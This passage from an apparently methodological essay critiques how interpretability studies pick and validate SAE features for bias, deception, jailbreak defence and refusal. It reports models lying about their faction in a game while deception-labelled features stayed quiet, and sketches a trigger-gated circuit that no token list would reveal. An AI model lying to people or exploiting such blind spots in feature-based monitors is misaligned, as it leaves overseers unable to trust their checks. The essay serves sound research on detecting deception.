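Anthropic's earlier study *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) found that the effects of bias features did not always match their labels. Researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet by the contexts that activate them and measured their effects on multiple-choice tests. Strengthening a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

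A list of promoted tokens probably wouldn't have predicted these effects either, because the answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter, and the letter of the biased answer can change from question to question. As with features that copy words, the measure should score whichever token fills a role, here "the biased answer", rather than a fixed token. Anthropic estimated the answer probabilities from ten samples per question, which gives a standard error of up to 16 percentage points on each question. Reading the probabilities directly would have avoided this sampling error, but the researchers say it would have taken significant engineering.

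*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) defines deception features by their effect alone, without using labels. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce a layer's output from that layer's input. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if the model failed to reveal a secret key. They steered features one at a time and found 112 that flipped the answer, which they called deception features.

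This definition is too broad. The steering changed an activation $x$ to $x + 5x$ or $x - 5x$, so it made the feature six times as strong or reversed it at four times its original strength. Any feature that garbles the answer at that strength could hide the key and count as deceptive. The control groups appear to come from the same 112 features. If so, we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary feature would meet the definition.

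### A defence built from word lists

Wu, Yuan and colleagues used their mutual-information word lists to choose features for a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. GPT-4o-mini read the explanations and picked 141 safety-related features in layer 8 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. While the model wrote its answers, the researchers replaced these features' usual contributions with a fixed one:

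$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} a_i d_i + \beta\, \bar d_S$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen features, $\bar d_S$ is the average of their decoder directions, and $\beta$ sets the strength. They repeated the test with features chosen from the passage-based explanations, TopAct and N2G.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 6.5 |
| Features chosen by mutual information | 73.2% | 6.0 |
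| Features chosen by N2G | 80.6% | not given |
| Features chosen by TopAct | 83.0% | not given |
| A reminder in the prompt to answer responsibly | 73.0% | 6.3 |

The drop of 8.4 points is probably real. Every attack rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which fits a test set of 500 prompts. With that many prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points. The changes with N2G and TopAct could easily be due to chance. So only the whole procedure found a set of features that affects refusals.

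This result doesn't show that the mutual-information statistic caused the improvement. As in the earlier test of these explanations, the three methods differ in more than the statistic, and the comparison omits the plain logit readout. The methods may also have selected different numbers of features, and the comparison doesn't include 141 random features. The researchers also tuned $\beta$, and the method worked only at layer 8. At layers 16 and 24, attacks succeeded 83.6% and 82.6% of the time.

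Averaging is another problem. If 141 directions of length 1 had nothing in common, their average would have a length of only 0.08. The defence therefore mainly adds whatever the chosen features share, and a few bad explanations would hardly change it. One feature in a safety category has the summary "Emergency response and location tracking" and words such as "contact", "phone" and "burning". That feature seems unlikely to make a model refuse a harmful request, but it may not matter in an average of 141.

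Wu, Yuan and colleagues also tried removing 48 features related to harmful content. Attacks still succeeded 81.0% of the time, and helpfulness fell to 5.9. So harmful words in a feature's explanation were a poor guide to what would make the model safer. The reminder in the prompt worked as well as the 141 features and reduced helpfulness less.

Tests of a refusal feature also need to include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would resist all jailbreaks. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that strengthening refusal features made the model refuse more safe prompts and score lower on benchmarks.

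### Keyness on the input side

Most other studies choose safety features based on when they activate. Some of their selection rules are effectively keyness statistics, with features in place of words and prompts in place of texts.

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, wrote descriptions for 1,758 features of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. They started from pairs of queries, one about the topic and one with the topic removed but the rest kept as similar as possible. This is the same idea as comparing Romeo with the other characters of his own play. If a feature is active in a share $p$ of the topic queries and a share $q$ of their partners, it has to pass two thresholds:

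$$\text{precision} = \frac{p}{p+q} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = p$$

Precision ranks features in the same order as the log ratio. Recall is the share of topic queries in which a feature is active, so it works like a count of texts. A feature that is active in 3 of 1,000 topic queries and in none of their partners has perfect precision, but its recall of 0.003 rules it out.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, also use paired prompts but have no such safeguard. They describe their features as consistently active in one half of the pairs and not in the other, but their formula only requires an average activation above zero in one half and exactly zero in the other. A feature that fires on a single prompt would pass, just as "brucellosis" tied for first among the academic keywords because it never occurred in the reference corpus.

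Strengthening the selected features and switching off their opposites raised Gemma-2-2B's refusals of harmful requests from 94% to 100%. A simpler method, which adds the average difference between the two halves of the pairs and needs no SAE, reached 99%, or two fewer refusals on the 200 prompts.

*SAFER* (2025) looks for features whose activations differ most between preferred and rejected answers, then has GPT-4o rate how relevant each feature is to safety. The features belong to a reward model, which scores an answer instead of predicting its next token. Top-token lists have no clear meaning for such a model, so a feature's effect has to be measured by the change in the score.

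None of these selection rules measures what a feature does to the output. Weng and colleagues call their findings mainly correlational and report only preliminary steering of a few features.

### When no token list looks alarming

A list of harmless tokens says little about a feature that acts through later layers. Suppose a feature's readout scores are all close to zero, and a neuron in a later layer combines it with a trigger in the text. The neuron's output is

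$$\max(0,\; a + c - 1.5)\; u$$

where $a$ is 1 if the feature is active, $c$ is 1 if the trigger is present, and $u$ is a vector that raises the logit of " approve" by 8. With only the feature or only the trigger, the output is zero. With both, the logit rises by 4, and a probability of 0.01 becomes 0.36. The logit readout would show nothing. Removing the feature would also show nothing, unless the contexts happened to include the trigger.

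Even if a measured list included " approve", it would look harmless, because the harm depends on what the model is approving. The list for a feature for lying would also look harmless, because lies mostly use the same words as honest answers.

Testing more contexts reduces the risk of missing a harmful effect but doesn't eliminate it. If a feature has no harmful effect in $n$ independent contexts, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), or 0.3% after a thousand contexts. This bound doesn't cover kinds of context that the researcher didn't sample. Averages can also hide effects, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, and Hoang and colleagues found that very few features change the logits in the same direction every time.

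*The Secret Agenda* (2025) gives a practical example with feature labels instead of token lists. It had 38 models play a game in which lying about one's faction helps to win, and all of them lied. In the Gemma and Llama models with public SAEs, the features with automatic labels about deception were rarely active during the lies, so anyone monitoring those features would have concluded that the models were honest. Turning the features up or down did not stop the lying. This doesn't show that the labels are always wrong, because lying in a game may well use different features from lying to a user.

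Weng and colleagues found a smaller case of the same problem. They asked Qwen about 20 pornographic websites and identified three features whose activity mostly matched its answers. For onlyfans.com, Qwen gave the right category with high confidence while all three features were nearly inactive, so something else in the model must have carried the information.

A behavioural test that finds no misalignment isn't conclusive either. In OpenAI's persona experiments, feature #10 became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The activations revealed the problem before the score did, but only because the researchers already knew which feature to watch.

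### What to report

The studies differ in how they describe features and in which checks they make:

| Study | Source of the description | Corrections to the token list | Test of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 study (feature 2896) | Logit readout, enrichment | None | None |
| Anthropic | Activating text | No token list | Steering on multiple-choice tests |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Activating text, logit readout | None visible | Steering up and down; loss on advice datasets |
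| Wu, Yuan and colleagues | Mutual-information word lists | Normalization across features | Steering on jailbreaks and ordinary requests |
| Weng and colleagues | Activating text, paired queries | No token list | Preliminary steering |
| Vetter and colleagues | Existing labels, activating text | No token list | Steering up and down; random features |
| *The Secret Agenda* | Automatic labels | No token list | Features turned up and down during a game |

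The three studies with token lists all computed them from the weights alone, so the lists include no probabilities or measure of dispersion. Wu, Yuan and colleagues use a fixed vocabulary, which avoids word fragments, but one of their lists still contains "detect", "detected" and "detection" as separate words.

Five pieces of information would let readers judge a token list for themselves. The examples continue the invented refusal feature from the start of this section:

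| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Model, SAE and layer; removal or amplification; strength; treatment of the reconstruction error | Removal at layer 12, reconstruction error kept, average KL divergence 0.10 |
| Effect size | Log ratio and Delta P | 1.02 and 0.205 |
| Frequency | Probability without and with the feature | 0.200 and 0.405 |
| Dispersion | Number of contexts and documents; DP of the change | 80 contexts from 80 documents, DP 0.12 |
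| Grouping rule | Which forms count as one item, and which tokens were left out | All forms of "sorry" merged, known undertrained tokens removed |

If the list comes from the logit readout alone, the intervention entry should be "none", and the frequency and dispersion entries stay empty. Claiming that the feature causes refusals also requires measuring the refusal rate over whole responses to harmful and harmless requests, both for that feature and for random features at the same KL divergence.
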